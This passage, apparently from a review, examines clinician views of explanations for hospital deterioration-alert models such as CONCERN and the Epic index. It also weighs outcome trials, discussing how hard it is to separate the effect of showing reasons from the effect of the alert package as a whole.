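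Clinicians judged the score's accuracy mainly by comparing its colour with their own impression of the patient. They trusted it more when the two agreed and less when they didn't, for example when a patient who worried them was green. Some treated the score as one piece of information among many, so a mismatch bothered them less. Some also gave this as a reason they did not need a detailed explanation.

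Many who wanted an explanation wanted to know which single input had turned a patient yellow or red. Schwartz notes that many models cannot give such a simple answer, and that it would be wrong to read the factors as causes. Some staff also questioned CONCERN's process variables. One physician asked what "vital sign frequency" meant. A nurse doubted that the frequency of notes could predict deterioration, since this nurse wrote one at the end of every shift whether or not anything had happened.

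One physician described a patient whose score turned yellow because staff were documenting a lot for reasons unrelated to deterioration. Knowing what the score relied on helped the physician see why it was wrong. Ideally, a list of reasons would help staff understand a false alarm in the same way. This is only one anecdote, and the physician did not say whether the list had helped.

Some nurses said they had changed their charting, or would change it, to make the score match their own view of the patient. One worried about putting comments in the wrong boxes. Changing charting to influence the score could make it more accurate if the chart then included a concern that would otherwise be missing, but could also make it less reliable, because the model learned from nurses who were not trying to influence it. Showing nurses that their charting drives the score may therefore change how they chart,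 which the model depends on.

### Forming and testing a diagnosis

Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals. Both hospitals used the Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System, which applies a simple rule to turn one set of vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more, much as NEWS2 does. Nurses still complained that, despite their training, nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how the system produced its scores.

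Participants used alerts to form and test ideas about what was wrong with a patient. A nurse manager described starting with the worst possibilities. If a patient had a high score and a fast pulse, the manager would think of a blood clot in the lung and then try to rule it out. Doctors wanted one screen showing the size and direction of each input's effect alongside recent trends and medications.

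A junior doctor wanted to change the criterion for a reading that was not a concern and see the new score. This is similar to the test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead of attributions, but the new score would not show how the patient would respond to treatment.

Participants also feared tunnel vision. A nurse educator had seen colleagues fixate on sepsis when the patient had an unrelated problem. Blythe and colleagues therefore advise against suggesting diagnoses before someone has assessed the patient. But three of the clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted a more detailed analysis of possible causes, and one junior nurse wanted the tool to show suspected sepsis up front.

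A list of inputs falls somewhere between these positions. It doesn't name a disease, but if the woman with the new hip is breathing fast because she is bleeding, a list that draws attention to her chest could delay the diagnosis.

### Differences by role and experience

In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) held three focus groups with 21 staff from a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh. The participants reviewed five SHAP displays for a model that predicts death in hospital. Nurses wanted information they could act on, including alerts to important changes and evidence to justify calling a physician. They tended to prefer simple, fixed displays. Physicians wanted help with assessing patients and deciding whom to see first, and they preferred displays they could explore.

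Both groups wanted related inputs combined, with everything about blood pressure shown as one item, for example, because this was easier to read. Combining inputs is also the simplest remedy for dilution. Participants thought less of the model when they learned of limitations such as not accounting for correlations among inputs. They also disliked reasons that ignored treatment. For example, a low coma score means little in a sedated and paralysed child, but it could put that child at the top of a risk list.

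The differences between nurses and physicians should be treated with some caution, because all the nurses attended the same session and may have influenced one another. Other interviews provide mixed evidence of such differences. The Brisbane doctors wanted the probability of a specific event, while nurses put more weight on advice about how to respond to each score. But Schwartz found that nurses and prescribers had largely similar views on trust in CONCERN.

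Experience may matter as much as role. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when a tool is new or a clinician is junior, and that they matter less as users become familiar with the tool. This is plausible, and clinicians in Brisbane also said that prediction models would have been most useful early in their careers. However, only two of the Australian participants tied the need for explanations to experience. The researchers also interviewed people only once, before they had used the tool, so the claim about change over time is a forecast.

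### Misread charts

Clinicians can like an explanation that they have misunderstood. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Their prototype used seven blood measurements to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure would suddenly worsen. Each participant saw three explanations of one prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of "what-if" scenarios, and a short rule with two measurements.

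Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first, and many praised its bars and colours. But seven had trouble understanding it, and several found the axis labels and units unclear until an interviewer explained them. Six read the three rows of the what-if table as successive measurements of one patient, when they were separate hypothetical cases, a mistake that could lead a clinician to think a patient was improving. The participants made these errors even though the interviewers had briefly introduced each explanation, and a nurse who opens a similar chart on a night shift may have no one to ask.

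Participants wanted the chart to include normal ranges and changes over time. A bar for creatinine shows how much the value moved the prediction, but a clinician also needs to know whether the value is abnormal and whether it is rising. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

Some participants read more into the SHAP chart than it showed. Nine gave favourable answers when asked what it revealed about the prediction's accuracy, but a SHAP chart doesn't measure whether a prediction is right. One cardiologist would also use the chart when deciding on drug doses, although the model was trained to predict worsening heart failure, not the effects of drugs. Another warned that someone might give an inappropriate transfusion after seeing a lower predicted risk at a higher haemoglobin in the what-if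 table.

### Surveys after real alerts

Surveys sent soon after an alert depend less on memory and imagination than interviews about a prototype do. *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning–Based Early Warning System Designed to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues, 2019) reports surveys of staff after 362 sepsis alerts. Among respondents, 30% of nurses and 9% of providers (the clinicians who prescribe treatment) said the alert had changed the patient's management. This may be because nurses count an extra set of vital signs as a change, while doctors count only a new test or treatment. Doctors may also have already known about the problem.

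The trade article *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis* summarises a survey about an earlier system, which had a more favourable result. Researchers gave out 494 paper forms within two hours of 247 alerts and got 232 back. Staff reported a change in care in about half of cases, although they considered about 80% of the patients stable both before and after the alert. In a third of cases, they thought the values behind the alert were wrong or unimportant. The systems and surveys differed, so the difference in results does not show that the machine-learning alert was worse. Both surveys also rely on staff to report changes in care, and staff who found an alert useful may have been more willing to fill in a form.

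Staff who dislike alerts complain mostly about when they fire. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, 42 of 80 trainee doctors found both their hospital's sepsis alert and its accompanying advice tool unhelpful. Of the 67 who found at least one unhelpful, about three-quarters said the tools often fired for patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and more than two-thirds said the alert was redundant because the right orders were already in place. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff views, lists lack of transparency as one reason for distrust, along with false alarms, alert fatigue and complexity. A list of reasons for the alert could help staff dismiss a false alarm faster, but they would still have to stop and read it.

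### Who was asked, and by whom

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Researchers' link to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonekaboni and colleagues | 10 intensive care and emergency clinicians | Hypothetical alerts | The intensive care scenario drew on the team's own model |
| Barda and colleagues | 21 children's intensive care staff | Prototype displays | The team built the model and displays |
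| Schwartz | 17 hospital clinicians | CONCERN in use | The interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team |
| Blythe and colleagues | 15 nurses and doctors | A points-based score in use | The interviewers did not work for the hospitals |
| Rahman and colleagues | 14 intensive care clinicians | Prototype, two correct alerts | The tool came from the group's earlier work |
| Haas and colleagues | 15 heart failure clinicians | Prototype, one patient | One interviewer helped develop it |

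Most participants were talking to people with a stake in the tool and may have softened their criticism out of politeness, a risk Schwartz acknowledges. Several teams also recruited through colleagues and professional contacts, which tends to attract people interested in the technology. Most of the Toronto clinicians already knew something about machine learning in medicine. The Brisbane interviewers had fewer ties to the hospitals, and their participants were blunt about alerts that discouraged nurses from thinking for themselves.

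The two studies are also not fully independent. Rahman and colleagues adapted many of their questions from Schwartz's, which probably helps explain why clinicians in both studies talked about agreement with their own judgement. Interviews of this size can identify problems such as a confusing label, but they cannot show how common those problems are among ward staff.

### Agreement with the clinician's own view

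The most consistent finding is that clinicians trust an explanation that matches what they already think. Twelve of the 14 Australian participants said something like this. In the German study, ten of 15 said the SHAP chart fitted their experience. One cardiologist was pleased to see NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, at the top because "that matches what I would have guessed at first glance". But the internist objected, "I already knew that," when the short rule listed two familiar measurements.

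A list that repeats a clinician's view can still help in dealing with colleagues. The clinicians in Toronto saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients, and a nurse who used CONCERN said a red score could support a request for treatment. This could help a junior nurse persuade a reluctant doctor to come, but it could also give the tool too much authority. One junior doctor in the Australian study feared that such tools would become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people would trust a number over a colleague's intuition.

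Clinicians' agreement with a list is also a poor test of whether it describes the model. If a program listed the three readings furthest from normal without using the model, its list for the woman with the new hip would probably be "breathing rate, pulse, extra oxygen", the same three items as a real attribution. Clinicians would find its lists plausible for nearly every patient, including those whose alerts came mostly from length of stay or charting habits. For those patients, an accurate list would look strange, and staff would trust it less.

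One senior doctor in the Australian study preferred "method two" because it "fits with my ground truth". The published quotation does not identify which of the two patients the doctor was discussing, but for one of them, method two's list omitted the vital sign that triggered the alarm. Even the list that included this sign did not necessarily show what the model relied on, because a model can predict an alarm mainly from other inputs.

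A list of important inputs can be most useful when it differs from the clinician's view but still makes sense. Clinicians in Toronto especially wanted to see these inputs when a prediction contradicted their own judgement, and a senior doctor in the Australian study said that a plausible explanation would make them rethink. But disagreeing with CONCERN made its users trust it less.

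## Outcome studies of deployed alerts

Clinicians' opinions of an alert may not match its effect on patients, so outcome studies compare how patients fare with and without it. Several recent studies found fewer deaths or emergencies with the alert, but every hospital introduced a package of changes, and the reasons shown to staff for each alert were only one part of it.

### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti and colleagues ran a cluster-randomised trial that randomly assigned 37 whole hospital units to CONCERN, the score built on nurses' charting, and 37 to usual care. The units were in four hospitals across two health systems in the north-eastern United States, and each system ran the trial for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. Randomising whole units suits this kind of alert because a nurse who had learned to watch the coloured icon for one patient would probably carry that habit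 over to the next.

Staff saw the icon only for patients on CONCERN units. The hospitals kept the same rules for calling for help in both groups. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays, 33,024 of them in the CONCERN group.

| Outcome | CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
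| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Average length of stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |

The first three ratios compare event rates during the stay, so 0.64 means a 36% lower rate of death. Cardiac arrests and 30-day readmissions did not differ significantly.

These figures come from the June 2024 preprint; the trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The preprint reports an 11.2% fall in length of stay, but its ratio and hours both give about 8.6%. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later review of randomised trials, also lists a published correction to the trial, so the exact numbers warrant some caution.

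However, unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by a quarter. Rossetti and colleagues see this as part of the benefit, since patients who reach intensive care early are more likely to survive. That is plausible, but most studies in this field, including the work behind CONCERN's own model, count such a transfer as a deterioration. The increase could also include patients who would have recovered on the ward.

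The rise in transfers also complicates the death count. The analysis counted only each patient's first event, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer. If CONCERN led staff to move dying patients sooner, the deaths in the first row of the table would have fallen even if no one was saved. But this can't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers, so even if all 58 extra patients later died, they would account for less than half of the drop in deaths.

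Twelve of the usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with nine of the CONCERN units, which affects the size of the benefit because patients in intensive care die more often. NEJM Journal Watch calculates from the raw percentages that hospitals would need to use CONCERN for 250 patients to prevent one death. The number is closer to 300 when calculated from the adjusted ratio, which accounts for time in intensive care.

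The trial also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of the outcomes occurred. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders sooner, more dying patients would have been excluded on the CONCERN units than on the other units. Even so, a large randomised trial with a clear difference in deaths is better evidence for the package than any of the other studies here.

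### A before-and-after study in New Jersey

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) describes a study of the Epic index by Nahass, Hanna and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. The hospital system tried the index at its academic medical centre, then extended it to ten more hospitals. The study compared high-risk patients from before and after the rollout, 23,132 in all. High risk meant a score above 60, the level at which the software messages the rapid response team.

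| Outcome among high-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Rapid response team called | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The raw percentages imply a 24% fall, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences between the two groups of patients.

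A before-and-after study has no group that shows what would have happened without the alert, so any other improvement in care over the same years counts towards the result. The group of high-risk patients could also have changed in ways that the adjustment missed. Suppose 100 patients used to score above 60 in a month and 23 of them died. If nurses then began to take vital signs more often, they might catch brief peaks in 20 less sick patients, none of whom die. The death rate would fall from 23% to 19% with no change in the number of deaths.

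The rapid response team figures are another reason for caution. For every 100 high-risk patients, the adjusted result is roughly 3 fewer deaths and the team was called for about 12 more patients. If those extra calls accounted for the whole reduction, one in four would have had to prevent a death, which seems far too many. Some of the reduction may have come from earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway, from other parts of the programme, or from unrelated changes.

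The researchers attribute the benefit to the combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the electronic record and the automatic messages. The study's senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, said it was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026) reports that the project also led the health system to standardise its rapid response teams and keep a full team available at all hours. Better staffing at night could reduce deaths even without the alerts.

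Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the software also holds back messages about patients already receiving intensive care, patients receiving comfort care, and patients who had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the past six hours. These rules cut repeated alerts, which may have made the team more willing to respond to the rest. The study cannot prove Pennic's claim that early bedside visits prevent unnecessary intensive care, for the same reason that it cannot prove the effect on deaths. Pennic treats the steady number of transfers as proof of this claim.

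The message to the team gives the primary reason for the alert, but the published results do not separate the effect of giving that reason from the effect of sending a critical-care team to the bedside.

### Stanford's pilot and the comparison at 65

Stanford Medicine reports that its pilot of the same index covered 6,392 admissions to two general medicine units between January 2021 and June 2022. The index flagged 601 of them at least once, about 33 a month. Staff documented the required steps for about 70% of alerts, and the hospital met its goal of a 20% reduction in deterioration events. The case study does not establish how much of that reduction would have happened without the pilot.

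The pilot's surveys suggest how the alert might have worked. Of 52 nurses, 30 replied, and about nine in ten of those said the alert changed how they cared for patients. Bedside nurses checked flagged patients more often or more thoroughly, and charge nurses adjusted who looked after whom. Half of the 19 trainee doctors surveyed said they took no action themselves, though many of them heard from the nurse afterwards. These effects come from knowing that a patient has been flagged, and a nurse doesn't need to know which inputs raised the score to visit that patient more often.

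Gallo and colleagues later evaluated the alert with a regression discontinuity design, which uses the alert's fixed threshold of 65. The alert fired for the woman with the new hip because her score reached 66. A patient whose score peaked at 64 would have been almost as ill but would have had no alert. Comparing patients just above and just below the threshold is therefore close to a natural experiment, as long as nothing else changes at 65.

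Sicker patients have higher scores, so the researchers cannot just compare all patients above the alert threshold with all those below it. Instead, they estimate the trend on each side and measure the gap between the two trends at the threshold. Suppose 20% of patients whose scores peak at 55 later have an emergency, and 25% of those whose scores peak at 60. The trend predicts 30% at 65. If the rate among patients who just reach 65 is 20%, the alert has probably prevented emergencies in 10 of every 100 such patients.

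Gallo and colleagues studied 9,938 patients admitted to four general medicine units between January 2021 and November 2022, and included 963 of them in the main analysis. At the alert threshold of 65, the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. The 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The researchers found no sign that patients' measured characteristics also changed abruptly at the threshold, which supports the comparison.

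The result applies only to patients near the threshold and provides little evidence about a patient with a score of 90, whose condition is probably obvious to everyone. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the alert did not reduce mortality and that the study did not assess the model separately from the steps staff had to follow.

The choice of outcome also matters. The Stanford study counted a rapid response call as a bad event, while the New Jersey alert was meant to bring the rapid response team sooner. A nurse and doctor who have just met about a patient may feel less need to call the team, which would improve Stanford's measured outcome even if the patient's health did not improve. Fewer calls could equally mean that the nurse and doctor had dealt with the problem early.

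Stanford's design, unlike those of the other two studies, offers a clue about the reasons. The mobile alert lists no inputs, and the breakdown of the score in the electronic record was apparently available for patients with scores on both sides of the threshold of 65. Only the flag, the banner, the message and the required meeting changed at the threshold. The breakdown could have contributed to the gap only if the alert prompted staff to open it, or if they used it in the meeting. The Stanford team gives most of the credit to the meeting. In an interview, *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration to boost patient care* (Medical Xpress, 2024), the team described the model as "accurate enough to warrant a conversation".

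### Trials that showed or hid the alert

Some earlier studies scored all patients the same way but sent alerts for only some of them. This design separates the effect of the alert from that of the score better than a before-and-after study does, because the same scoring rule would have triggered alerts in both groups.

Outcome studies of deployed alerts have had mixed results. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* reports on 571 patients randomised on eight medical units at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. Software sent alerts to the rapid response team for one group and hid them for the other. Intensive care transfers were similar, at 17.8% of patients whose alerts were sent and 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. A trial of this size could have missed a difference of several percentage points, but it doesn't support the idea that alerting the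 team is enough by itself to reduce transfers.

*Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of such tools, describes another randomised trial, by Bailey and colleagues in 2013. Their alerts correctly identified patients at high risk of intensive care or death, but sending the alerts in real time to the nurse manager, who may not have been looking after the patient, had no measurable effect on either outcome.

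Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports a more favourable result from a study of 2,740 patients on four units in New York. Staff stepped up care more often and fewer patients died where software sent the alerts to nurses and doctors or to a rapid response team than where it created alerts without sending them. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the units or their patients may explain some of the gap.

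Yin and colleagues pooled randomised trials from outside intensive care. Six of the 28 included trials contributed to the comparison of deaths. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds of death were lower with the technology than with standard care.

| Type of surveillance | Deaths, odds ratio (95% interval) | Intensive care transfers, odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules or points | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
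| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

Every interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and serious harm, and Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all of the comparisons as very low. These results do not contradict the CONCERN trial, because the pooled mortality analysis did not include it. That analysis has 13,716 observations, fewer than CONCERN's 60,893 stays, and the review excluded from its main analysis any results reported as hazard ratios, as CONCERN's deaths were. A 2026 overview of reviews, *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, also calls the evidence that these systems improve outcomes limited and inconsistent.

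A model can predict deterioration well without helping patients. In their review, Yin and colleagues suggest that results may depend on how the alert appears, how it fits into existing work and what response follows. The list of reasons is part of how the alert appears, but they group trials by type of surveillance and do not test whether showing reasons matters.

### What changed together

| Part of the package | CONCERN | RWJBarnabas | Stanford |
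|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Based on nurses' charting, updated hourly | Epic index, updated every 15 minutes | Epic index, updated every 15 minutes |
| Message | Coloured icon that interrupts no one | Push message to the response team, plus alerts in the record | Flag, banner and mobile message |
| Reasons | Factors on a second screen | One, in the message | None in the message; all measures in the record |
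| Response | No new rule | Response team told directly | Bedside check, then a meeting within two hours |
| Preparation | Presentations, posters and pocket cards | Staff education and round-the-clock teams | Design sessions with clinicians and shared success stories |

Other systems also combine alerts with changes to care. For example, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian evaluation of CHARTwatch, whose alerts came with a set pathway for high-risk patients. Hospitals have good reason to do this, since an alert that nobody has prepared for is unlikely to help. But a comparison with usual care then measures only the combined effect of the alerts and the pathway.

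A trial that compares usual care with a package of an alert and a reason list cannot separate the list's effect from the alert's. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 patients die with usual care and 7 die with the package. This result could arise if the alert prevented all 3 deaths and the list added nothing, if the alert prevented 1 death and the list another 2, or if the alert prevented 4 and the list caused 1 by persuading staff to accept a wrong prediction. Experiments on over-reliance have not ruled out that last possibility.

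A larger trial would measure the difference of 3 more precisely but would not show how much each part of the package contributed to it. Randomising wards to receive the whole package would not separate the parts either. The parts may also depend on each other. Staff who have no time to read the list during a busy shift could still find it useful in a required meeting, so its effect at Stanford might differ from its effect on a ward with no such meeting.

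CONCERN comes closest to a test of a display alone, since the hospitals added no meeting and no automatic call to the response team. But a doctor could still respond to a yellow icon by going straight to the bedside, without seeing the factors on the second screen. Removing that screen would change little if most of the benefit came from such visits, but it could lead to more deaths if the factors persuaded doctors to take nurses' concerns seriously, as Rossetti and colleagues suggest.

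### Comparisons between hospitals

Among deployed alerts with published outcomes, Stanford's message is the closest example of one that gives no reasons. The emergencies it was meant to prevent became less common, so a message can be part of a successful package without listing any inputs, though listing them might still have helped.

Ranking the three systems by results is even less informative. CONCERN gives the most detailed reasons and has the largest relative effect, a 36% lower rate of death, compared with 18% lower odds in New Jersey, where the team gets one reason. In absolute terms the order reverses. CONCERN's raw death rate was 0.4 percentage points lower than usual care's, while the rate in New Jersey fell by 4.5 points. CONCERN's trial included patients at every level of risk, whereas the New Jersey study included only patients with high scores, and nearly a quarter of such patients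 died in the period before the rollout. Stanford cannot be ranked because its main outcome was not death.

The same system can even give different results within one hospital. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a study by Evans and colleagues, who introduced a points-based score with pager alerts on two wards and followed 6,289 patients in 2012 and 2013. On one ward, which had older patients with several illnesses, deaths fell, while transfers to intensive care, emergency team calls and length of stay all rose. On the other ward, nothing changed. Since results differed this much between wards with the same alert, a difference between hospitals with different alerts is poor evidence about any one feature of the display.

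### The missing test of the list

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned hospital staff to receive deterioration alerts with or without reasons and then compared patient outcomes. The trials that showed or hid an alert did so for the whole message, so they cannot separate the effect of any reasons it gave from the effect of the alert itself.

Records of how often staff opened the factors would be a weaker substitute, but none appear to have been published for the CONCERN trial. Staff had to double-click to open the factors, and a computer could easily have counted those clicks. The supplement by Rossetti et al. describes the screen and the training for it in detail, and the software automatically logged errors at each step from data to score. Without a count of how often the factors were opened, readers cannot tell whether clinicians consulted the reasons for most red icons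 or for hardly any.

A count of how often staff open the factors behind an alert would still need careful interpretation. Staff are more likely to open them when a patient puzzles or worries them, so patients whose factors were opened might die more often even if the factors helped.

New trials are on the way, but they test alerts as a whole. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial of an alert that predicts cardiac arrest on South Korean wards. In a stepped-wedge trial, every group of patients eventually gets the new system, at a randomly assigned time. This protects the result from the general improvements over time that make the New Jersey study hard to interpret. If the reasons are introduced on the same day as the alert, however, the trial will not be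 able to separate their effect from the alert's.
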